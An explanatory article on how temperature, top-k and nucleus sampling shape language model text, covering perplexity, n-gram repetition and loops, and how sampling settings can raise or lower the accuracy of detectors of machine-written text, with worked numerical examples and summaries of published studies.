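# Sampling temperature and repetition in language model text, and their effect on detecting it

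## How sampling settings work, and how repetition and detection are measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To generate text, one word is chosen using those probabilities and added to the text, and the model runs again on the result. The sampling settings are numbers that control how the word is chosen, and temperature is the best known of them. With the same model and prompt, low settings tend to produce flat, predictable, repetitive text, while high settings tend to produce incoherent text.

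Detectors are programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing, and many measure properties that sampling settings change. Some compute how predictable the words are. Others learn from labelled examples and pick up predictability and repetition along with any other differences between the two groups. A detector's accuracy on a model at particular settings may therefore not hold for the same model at other settings. Someone checking a student essay or a product review usually cannot find out what the settings were.

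### Tokens and the choice of the next one

Language models work with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Most tokens in English are whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If u(i) is the logit of token i, then its probability is

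p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks one token, which joins the text, and the next set of probabilities depends on it. After "So long and thanks for", in the textbook's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Once the program has picked "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Every choice feeds back in this way, so an odd word or a repeated phrase goes on affecting the text long after the step that produced it.

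To see what each setting does, suppose the text so far is "The whale was found on the" and the vocabulary has only five tokens, with these probabilities: "beach" 0.50, "shore" 0.20, "sand" 0.15, "rocks" 0.10 and "ice" 0.05.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "beach". It involves no chance, so a model always continues the same text in the same way. It also produces generic writing, and in experiments with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, it often got stuck repeating the same text.

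Pure sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. For example, on a line from 0 to 1, "beach" might cover 0 to 0.50, "shore" 0.50 to 0.70, and "sand" 0.70 to 0.85, while other tokens cover the rest. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose range contains it, so 0.73 gives "sand". Claude Shannon proposed the method in 1948, and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge took it up in 1950.

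Pure sampling has a weakness that doesn't show up in a five-token vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes the incoherence of purely sampled text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a tiny probability, whose combined probability is too high. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tail tokens on average, and fewer than 1 passage in 28,000 will contain none. The other sampling settings mostly limit the effect of this tail without returning to greedy decoding.

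### Temperature

Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every logit by a number T and then applies the softmax as before. Because p(i) is proportional to exp(u(i)), dividing the logit by T has the same effect as raising the probability to the power 1/T. The constant that this introduces is the same for every token and cancels out, which leaves

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

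with q as the new probability. At T = 1 nothing changes, and the result is pure sampling.

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The five probabilities become their squares, 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.325. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 2/3, and the same steps give 0.39, 0.21, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.08.

"Beach" is ten times as likely as "ice" at T = 1, a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5, and less than five times as likely at T = 1.5. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. As T grows, every token's probability approaches the same value, 0.20 here.

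A modest change at each step compounds over many steps. If every step had the same five probabilities, ten draws in a row would all be the top token about once in 1,000 tries under pure sampling and about 70 times in 1,000 at T = 0.5.

The name "temperature" comes from physics, where a hot system moves among many states and a cold one settles into a few. Holtzman and colleagues trace temperature sampling to a 1985 paper by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network.

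### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Temperature thins the tail without removing it. Even at T = 0.5, "ice" turns up about once in 130 draws. Truncation methods remove the tail outright: they choose a set of tokens to keep, give every other token a probability of zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 again. If K is the set of tokens kept, then

q(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), summed over the tokens in K

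for each token in K, and q(i) = 0 for the others.

In top-k sampling, K is the set of the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the example keeps only "beach" and "shore", with rescaled probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. In nucleus sampling, or top-p, K is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. This p is a single setting, different from the probability p(i) of a token. With p = 0.8, adding probabilities from the most probable token down gives 0.50, then 0.70, then 0.85. The total passes 0.8 at the third token, so the method keeps three tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18.

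Top-k with k = 3 would have kept the same three tokens. The two methods can keep different tokens when the shape of the probabilities changes, as it does from one word to the next. After "The capital of France is", one token may have nearly all the probability. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 then keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 3 also keeps two unsuitable ones and, through the rescaling, makes them slightly more likely. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.01, nucleus sampling at 0.8 keeps eighty of them, while top-k with k = 3 keeps three and discards 97% of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling for this reason, and reported that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

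Users often combine temperature and top-p, and the order in which they are applied matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a study of why models slip into the wrong language mid-reply, describes a procedure that applies temperature first. In the whale example with a top-p threshold of 0.8, this procedure keeps two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and four at T = 1.5, because a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the same total. The fourth token is "rocks", with a probability of 0.15. If top-p came first, it would cut the list to three tokens before temperature flattened the distribution, and "rocks" could never appear. In the paper's own example, a Chinese word for "fox" is among the candidates after "the quick brown". With a threshold of 0.75, it has a 16% chance of being selected at T = 1 and no chance at T =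 0.5.

The same paper notes a second ambiguity. The original definition of the nucleus is the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches the threshold, but some software uses the largest set whose total stays at or below it. With the second definition, a threshold of 0.8 would keep only "beach" and "shore". Two experiments that both report "top-p 0.8" can therefore have used different procedures.

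Many programs offer further settings, among them a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already present in the text.

### Measuring predictability

A detector has only the finished text, so it has to estimate the probabilities behind it by running a language model, called the scoring model, over the words. The basic quantity is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives to the token that came next. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example, "beach" has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, "shore" 1.61, "sand" 1.90, "rocks" 2.30 and "ice" 3.00. A token with a probability of 1 would have a surprisal of 0.

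Suppose the model that generated the text also scores it, using its probabilities before any temperature or truncation is applied. The average surprisal that a given setting produces is the sum of −q(i) × ln p(i) over all possible tokens, where q(i) is the probability that the setting picks token i and −ln p(i) is that token's surprisal under the unchanged model.

| Setting | beach | shore | sand | rocks | ice | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
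|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.51 | 4.5 |

Perplexity, in the last column, is the exponential of the average surprisal. Equivalently, it is the nth root of the inverse of the whole text's probability, where n is the number of tokens. It can be read as a number of equally likely options. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three color words. If each color has a probability of one third, the perplexity of any sequence is 3. If "red" has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, though three words are still possible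 at every step. In the whale example, pure sampling gives about as much uncertainty as a fair choice among 3.8 tokens, and T = 0.5 gives about as much as a fair choice among 2.6.

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so a value such as 15 cannot be judged high or low without knowing the model. In the same chapter, Jurafsky and Martin compare three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on the same 1.5 million words from that paper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109. They also caution that perplexities are not exactly comparable between models whose tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut the same text differently.

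Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities, −Σ p(i) × ln p(i). It measures how uncertain the next token is. In the example it is 1.33 nats, which equals the average surprisal under pure sampling because pure sampling uses those same probabilities. At any other setting the two differ: average surprisal is 0.38 nats per token below the entropy at T = 0.5 and 0.18 above it at T = 1.5.

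That comparison is more informative than surprisal alone, because some passages leave any writer little choice. Entropy varies widely between positions. Marchisio and colleagues recorded 1,500 positions while Command R, a model from the company Cohere, answered Chinese prompts at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.75. The entropy averaged 0.36 and the nucleus averaged 1.6 tokens, so at most steps the model had one real candidate. At the nine positions where the reply slipped into English, the entropy averaged 1.23 and the nucleus 3.6 tokens.

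Short texts are hard for any detector that relies on average surprisal. In the whale example, the surprisal of a single token under pure sampling has a standard deviation of about 0.71 nats, nearly twice the 0.38-nat gap between pure sampling and T = 0.5, so one token is almost no use for telling the two apart. If a hundred tokens came from similar, independent choices, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.07 nats, and the gap would be more than five times that. Real tokens are not independent, so in practice longer texts still help, but by less than this.

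Token rank is a cruder measure that ignores the size of the probabilities. It is a token's position when the model sorts its vocabulary from most to least probable, so "beach" has rank 1 and "ice" has rank 5. Greedy decoding always picks rank 1. Top-k sampling never picks a rank above k, and top-p sampling at 0.8 never picks rank 4 or 5 in the example. Truncation therefore leaves some ranks unused, but this pattern is clear only when the scoring model is close to the one that wrote the text. Temperature doesn't exclude any ranks but changes how often each occurs. In the example, rank 1 occurs 50% of the time under pure sampling and 77% at T = 0.5.

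### Measuring repetition

Predictability requires a scoring model, whereas repetition can be counted on the page. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, and the n-gram duplication rate is

1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

It is 0 when no run of n tokens occurs twice and approaches 1 as the text repeats itself more and more.

If each word counts as one token, the sentence "the whale was found by the whale was found on the beach" has 12 tokens and 11 bigrams, or runs of two. "The whale", "whale was" and "was found" each occur twice, so there are 8 distinct bigrams and the repetition rate is 3/11, or 0.27. Of the 9 runs of four words, only "the whale was found" repeats, so the 4-gram rate is 1/9, or 0.11. The single-word rate is 5/12, or 0.42, because "the" repeats twice and "whale", "was" and "found" repeat once each.

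When n is small, the rate mostly picks up ordinary grammar. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 49% of the words in human-written Wikipedia articles had already occurred within the preceding 128 words, compared with 62% of the words their language model ranked as most probable next. Runs of four words distinguish model text from human text far better. When the model was given the first 50 words of a passage and continued it for 100 more by greedy decoding, the 4-gram rate averaged 0.442, against 0.006 for human text. A 100-word continuation contains 97 four-word runs, so the model duplicated about 43 of them per passage, and the human writers about one in every two passages.

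Different faults can produce a high repetition rate. In one continuation Welleck and colleagues print, the word "Portuguese" repeats until the text ends, and the rate is 0.744. In another, a character says "We're going to crash" again and again, and the rate is 0.787. In a third, a basketball player's biography, sentence after sentence gives a new date and then another team to which "he was named". Its rate is only 0.277 because the changing dates break up the runs, though a reader would notice the pattern at once. The rate also tends to rise with length, since a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, so comparisons between settings need passages of equal length.

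A repetition loop is a narrower case, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase and does not move on. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as a loop when a phrase of at least two tokens occurred three or more times in a row at its end, within a limit of 200 tokens. The whale sentence has a fairly high duplication rate but is not a loop, because the repetition stops and the sentence continues to the beach.

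All these measures cover repetition within a single text, and similarity between texts has to be measured separately. A hundred reviews that open with the same sentence may each have a duplication rate of zero, and only someone who reads several of them will notice the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues measured similarity between texts with Self-BLEU, which scores each generated passage by the word sequences it shares with all the other generated passages. It is based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. With top-k sampling at k = 40, fewer than 1 in 100 of their GPT-2 passages ended in a loop, but the passages were more alike than human texts, with a Self-BLEU score of 0.39 against 0.31. A detector that receives one document at a time can use only the repetition within that document.

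### Detectors and how to score them

Detectors are broadly either trained or zero-shot. A trained detector is a classifier, usually a language model itself, fitted to a collection of texts labelled "human" or "machine". It can use any regularity in that collection, including ones that nobody has named, and what it learns depends on the settings that produced its machine examples. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) notes that such detectors often reach 99% accuracy or better when suitable training data exist. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled texts. It runs a scoring model over the document, computes a number such as the average surprisal, and compares it with a threshold. The same paper points out that most of these methods assume that human text is more surprising to a language model than machine text is. That assumption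 is fragile, since the average surprisal more than doubles between the first and last rows of the table above, even though the model stays the same. Watermarks are a different kind of evidence. They are statistical patterns that the generating program inserts so that a matching program can find them.

The standard score for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine texts that the detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text.

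Suppose a detector treats low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Three human texts have perplexities of 12, 14 and 16, and three machine texts written at a low temperature have perplexities of 3, 4 and 13. The machine text has the lower perplexity in eight of the nine possible pairs of one machine text and one human text, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the same model instead wrote three texts at a high temperature, with perplexities of 40, 60 and 90, no machine text would have a lower perplexity than a human one, and the AUROC would be 0.

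A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss at telling which of two texts, one human and one machine-written, is the machine's. A detector with an AUROC of 0 separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order, so it flags every human text before any machine text. Dubois and colleagues found that changing only the sampling settings could lower a detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.01. Reversing the detector's rule would correct it in the second case but make it wrong in the first, and someone checking an essay does not know which case applies.

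An AUROC near 0.5 can also mislead, because it can hide a difference that another rule would detect. When all six machine texts from the example are pooled, the machine text has the lower perplexity in 8 of 18 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.44, close to chance. Yet a rule that flagged any text with a perplexity below 10 or above 30 would catch five of the six machine texts and flag none of the human ones. This AUROC counts only lower perplexity as a sign of machine text, but sampling settings can push a text's perplexity either below or above the human range.

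The AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas a school or publisher has to pick one, usually a strict one because false accusations are harmful. Some studies therefore report the share of machine texts a detector catches while wrongly flagging at most, say, 5% of human texts. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this measure.

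## GPT-2 and repetition loops, 2019

Holtzman and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling settings by keeping the language model fixed and changing only how it chose tokens. They used GPT-2 Large, one of four sizes of GPT-2, which has roughly 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens with each method and compared them with human text from the web.

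| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | 0.93 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.00 | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | 0.94 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
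| Top-k 40 with T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding, keeps several unfinished texts at once, here 16. At each step it tries possible next tokens for each text and keeps only the 16 most probable results. The aim is to find the most probable passage as a whole, which greedy decoding can miss because it commits to one token at a time.

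Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with a perplexity near 1.5, so a typical token had a probability of about two thirds, compared with about one twelfth in human text. Pure sampling produced text with a perplexity of 22.73, almost twice the human figure. Machine text can therefore have lower or higher perplexity than human text, and a rule that flags only low perplexity will miss the purely sampled text.

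Of the 5,000 greedy passages, 3,683 ended in a loop. At the human rate, only 14 would have. Pure sampling gave 11 loops and nucleus sampling 18, and with counts this small, chance alone could explain the differences among 11, 14 and 18. Adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling, a common combination at the time, raised the count from 39 to 443, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

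The rule counts a loop only when text occurs three times in a row at the end of a passage, so it misses some repetition. A 70-token paragraph can't fit three times into 200 tokens, so the rule misses repeated paragraphs of that length, and it also misses repetition that starts midway through a passage and then stops. The rule also makes beam search look better than it is. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams produced fewer loops largely because the passages got shorter, so the 28.94% for beam search is weak evidence that searching harder for probable text reduces repetition.

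### Self-BLEU, the Zipf coefficient and HUSE

The other three columns measure variety within a collection of texts, the use of common and rare words, and how easily a classifier can separate the machine text from human text.

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU, a measure of similarity between texts, to catch generators that produce a small set of near-identical texts. Holtzman and colleagues drew 1,000 passages per method and compared each with the other 4,999. A low score can reflect any kind of variety, including gibberish, so the target is the human score of 0.31, and pure sampling's lower score of 0.28 is not an improvement on it.

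The Zipf coefficient measures how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. Under Zipf's law, which describes human language, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the coefficient. When s is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. At the human value of 0.93, it occurs about 12% as often. The coefficient separates these methods poorly, since every value in the table falls between 0.93 and 1.00. Beam search comes closer to the human value than nucleus sampling does, even though 28.94% of its outputs loop and its full frequency curve is far from that of human text.

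*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduced HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation, a score based on how well a classifier can tell human text from model text. The classifier uses each text's log-probability per word under the model and the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical the text seems. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the classifier is guessing and 0 means it never errs. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier needs only the text's probability under the model and its probability in human language. Nobody can compute the second, so the ratings stand in for it. On Reddit comments, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence actually occurred.

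Because the ratings are a substitute, a better classifier might always exist. A low HUSE score shows that machine text differs from human text, but a high score doesn't prove that they are alike.

In the HUSE paper's tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 on a headline-writing task raised the score based on human ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92 but lowered HUSE from 0.53 to 0.26. People found the individual headlines more typical, but the classifier could more easily tell the collection from human writing because the model wrote only the safest kind of headline. GPT-2 shows the same pattern. The HUSE scores in the table correspond to classifier error rates of 33.5% under pure sampling, 9.5% under top-k 40 and 4% under top-k 40 with T = 0.7.

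### How a loop sustains itself

Repeating a sentence can make a language model more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues fed their model the sentence "I don't know." repeatedly and recorded the probability of each token. The probability of "know" after "I don't" rose with each repetition, climbing toward 1. They saw the same trend in an LSTM, an older type of network that has no attention mechanism (the part of current models that looks back at earlier tokens).

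Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text, then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than at their first appearance. This held even for the random strings, so the effect depends little on meaning. The model has learned to copy, which is useful for names and set phrases, and a repeated sentence triggers that copying.

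They also found that when a sentence repeats, its probability rises faster and levels off higher if it was high to begin with. Low temperature therefore makes loops more likely before any have started, because it fills the text with probable sentences, which repeat most readily. Human writing rarely repeats this way, and consecutive sentence repetitions make up 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection.

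Once a loop has started, temperature affects the chance of leaving it. Suppose the model has only two possible tokens at each step, one that continues the loop and one that leaves it, and the probability of continuing is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 over three steps. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

| Step | Probability of staying, T = 1 | Probability of staying, T = 0.5 |
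|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The toy case understates the effect because real models usually have many ways to leave the loop, each with a small probability, and squaring shrinks small probabilities the most. If the probability of leaving is split equally among four tokens at every step, the chance of staying for all three steps is still 0.43 at T = 1 but rises to 0.88 at T = 0.5.

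The same multiplication works for real loops. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the text inside a loop is known in advance, so one can feed it to a model and multiply the probabilities of continuing at each step. Under pure sampling, the product shrinks with every step because there is always some chance of leaving the loop. Nucleus sampling removes that chance at any step where the loop's next token has a probability at or above the threshold p, because the nucleus then contains only that token. In the toy case, nucleus sampling at 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.48, and if the later probabilities stay above 0.9, the text never leaves the loop.

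Chen and Wang tested 150 phrases on each of eleven open models, repeating each phrase up to 200 times. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the phrases locked in a loop, depending on the model, and pure sampling locked none. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling lowers the probability enough to cause a lock from 0.9 to about 0.82. Because Chen and Wang planted the loops themselves, their figures describe what happens after a loop begins and don't measure how often one begins. In the GPT-2 experiment, nucleus sampling at 0.95 ended in a loop only 18 times in 5,000, most likely because it seldom entered one.

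### Which words lead back to themselves

The feedback explains why a model stays in a loop. A separate theory tries to explain how it gets there. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, replace the language model with a much simpler one, a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current word. Let B be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. Multiplying the table by itself k times gives a new table, B^k, whose entry in row i and column i is the probability of being back at word i after k steps. Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

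R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / m^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and m is the average number of words that can follow a word. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k words has to run twice before it counts as a repetition. Dividing by m^k accounts for the number of different paths that the text could have taken.

Greedy decoding allows one successor per word, so m = 1 and the division has no effect. If "I" always leads to "like", "like" to "it", "it" to "but" and "but" back to "I", the text repeats forever and R is infinite. If there are five words and each can follow any word, including itself, with a probability of 0.2, R is the sum of 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on, which is 0.25.

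From this definition they derive upper limits on R, one of which grows with the variance of the probabilities in B. This variance is greatest under greedy decoding and least under pure sampling. Truncation increases it by setting many probabilities to zero and raising the others. The theory therefore predicts more repetition from top-k or nucleus sampling than from untruncated sampling at the same temperature. The GPT-2 counts are in the predicted order, with 11 loops under pure sampling, 18 under nucleus sampling and 39 under top-k 40, though only the top-k count is clearly different from the pure sampling count.

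Another limit depends on what Fu and colleagues call inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to a given word. Many verbs and adjectives lead to "in", for instance, and "involved" does so almost every time. A word with high inflow is easy to return to, and each return is a chance to repeat what followed it before. They argue that high inflow, not high frequency, causes loops.

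Their remedy merges such pairs, for example "involved in", into one token. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, greedy decoding had an n-gram duplication rate of 0.733 and pure sampling 0.092. They then tuned the other methods until the output's perplexity was close to that of human text. At that point the three standard samplers had similar rates, with 0.215 for temperature alone, 0.195 for nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 0.188 for top-k 40, and the merged tokens had a lower rate of 0.156.

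The main objection, raised by Xu and colleagues, is that the theory's Markov chain has a one-word memory. The probability of "know" after "don't" is the same on the tenth repetition as on the first, so the theory cannot account for the feedback. Fu and colleagues extend their result to general language models, assuming that the real probabilities scatter around those of the Markov chain with an average error of zero. Inside a loop, the error is all in one direction because the probability of repeating keeps rising.

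Testing has also given little support to the role of inflow. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 pretrained models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, using only the last two tokens as context, to see where each path ended. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint was a high-inflow token. But high-inflow tokens also tend to be frequent, and the endpoint had unusually high inflow compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency in only 1 of the 13 models. The test is artificial, since no real model writes with only two tokens of context, but it is close to the setting the theory describes.

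*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), by Zihao Fu and others, offers the broader explanation that models repeat themselves because their training data is repetitive. Models repeated themselves much less when they were made to ignore repeated words during training. On this account, merging tokens worked because it removed repetition from the training text. Vera Zúñiga describes the control experiment behind that claim, in which merging only the repetitive pairs, a small fraction of the training words, worked as well as merging every high-inflow pair, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not.

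### The unreliable tail

Pure sampling has the opposite fault of producing incoherent text, which Holtzman and colleagues trace to the tail of low-probability words. One odd word can disrupt the text that follows because the model relies heavily on recent words and continues as if the odd one were part of the subject. In their example, which continues a text about whales, pure sampling invents the word "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird.

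An early draft of their paper estimated the size of the tail using a smaller model and a set of short stories. It counted as tail every token less probable than the one the human author had used, and these tokens held 0.31 of the probability on average. At that rate, a 20-token passage would avoid the tail about 6 times in 10,000. But a perfect model would give a similar figure, so the measurement is weaker evidence of model error than it seems. Suppose the five probabilities for the word after "The whale was found on the" were exactly right. Human writers would choose "beach" half the time, leaving 0.50 of the probability below their choice, and "shore" a fifth of the time, leaving 0.30. Averaged over all their choices, the tail would hold 0.34 of the probability, even though none of the tokens in it would be a mistake.

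The perplexities are better evidence. If GPT-2's probabilities matched human usage, its pure samples would have the same distribution as human text and so the same average surprisal. Instead, the samples have a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, which is a difference of 0.61 nats per token in average surprisal. Part of that gap comes from badly chosen tokens and the rest from the confused text that follows them, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

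Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a mathematical account of the tail in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. A language model computes tens of thousands of probabilities from an internal list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so it can't represent every pattern of probabilities found in language, and it gives some tokens probabilities that are too high. They prove that if the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than δ, it can't overestimate any probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). Discarding every token whose probability is below that value therefore removes all the tokens whose true probability is zero.

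The guarantee is coarse. With δ = 0.1 the cutoff is already 0.095, which in the whale example would remove "ice" and narrowly keep "rocks". With δ = 0.7 it is 0.5. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold also discards good tokens. Nucleus sampling sets a new cutoff at each step, which they interpret as a guess about where the model's errors are small.

### Whether people avoid the most probable word

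Even if low-probability tokens are bad, the most probable text is not the best, because it loops. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this comes from human language, not from a defect in the model. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose 1975 maxims of conversation imply that people don't state the obvious. A writer who leaves out the obvious avoids the most probable words, so choosing them would still be a mistake for a larger model trained the same way.

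The gap between human text and greedy text doesn't require writers to avoid the obvious, however. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but seeing it would be astonishing, because a typical sequence has about 40 tails. In the same way, writers who drew words according to their probabilities would almost never produce the most probable passage. If writers did tend to avoid the obvious, human text would have a surprisal above the entropy, the level that random drawing produces.

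For human texts from three tasks, Meister and colleagues subtracted the model's entropy at each position from the surprisal of the word the writer used, and the differences clustered around zero. This is consistent with the GPT-2 table, where human text was less surprising to the model than its own pure samples. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human to readers when its information content is close to the average for the language. This accounts for the failures of both greedy decoding and pure sampling without appealing to Grice.

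Evidence for the prediction about larger models is mixed. In 2023, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that modern models fall into greedy traps less often. But *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of the passages that recent models wrote without being given a topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops returning in models that reason at length before they answer.

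### The case for nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that only nucleus sampling met all of their criteria for resembling human text, but top-k sampling with k = 640 comes close in their table. It has the same Self-BLEU as nucleus sampling and produces loops exactly as often as human writers do. Its perplexity is 13.82, compared with 13.13 for nucleus sampling, and its HUSE is 0.94, compared with 0.97. People rated 200 passages per method, so if the classifier was also given 200 human passages, the HUSE difference comes to about six texts out of 400.

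"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" argues against top-k sampling with k = 640 because hardly anyone uses values above 100 and high values hurt coherence. The first reason is about users' habits. The second is plausible, since a fixed k ignores how many words could plausibly come next, but the HUSE scores, which include human ratings, show little sign of this harm. The paper gives temperature less attention. Perplexity was 10.25 at T = 0.9 and 22.73 at T = 1, so a temperature between them would have matched the human 12.38, but the table has no HUSE score for it.

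All of this comes from one model and one genre, web pages like those GPT-2 trained on. When Meister and colleagues had people rate short stories by GPT-2 models, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling all scored between 4.09 and 4.13, and the human stories scored 4.12. Later comparisons that first matched the samplers for diversity also found them nearly equal. The web-page results support the narrower claim that nucleus sampling at its usual settings came closer to human web text than temperature or top-k at theirs.

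Before Holtzman and colleagues made an adjustment, top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to 0 on HUSE, although people liked the text. The scores were low because truncation gives most of the vocabulary a probability of exactly zero, and human writers use some of those tokens. If 2% of the probability lies outside the nucleus on average, fewer than 1 human passage in 50 stays inside it for 200 tokens. HUSE's classifier could therefore label nearly every human text correctly by checking for tokens that the truncated model could not have generated.

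To get a usable score, they mixed 10% of the original distribution back into the truncated one. With nucleus sampling at 0.95, this lets in at most one token in 200 from outside the nucleus, so the text barely changed. The mixing mainly removed the zero probabilities that truncation gives to tokens outside the nucleus. The 0.97 in the table is for a classifier without that clue. With it, a classifier that knew the model, the prompt and the threshold could have told nucleus text from human text almost every time.

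## Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling at equal diversity

The GPT-2 comparison does not show whether nucleus sampling is a better method or merely had a milder setting. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling all make text more reliable but less diverse, and Holtzman and colleagues compared them at settings that reduced diversity by different amounts. A fairer test varies each method's setting over its whole range and compares quality at equal diversity. Plotting quality against diversity across these settings gives each method's quality-diversity trade-off curve. If two methods have the same curve, a user can get the same quality and diversity from either one by adjusting its setting.

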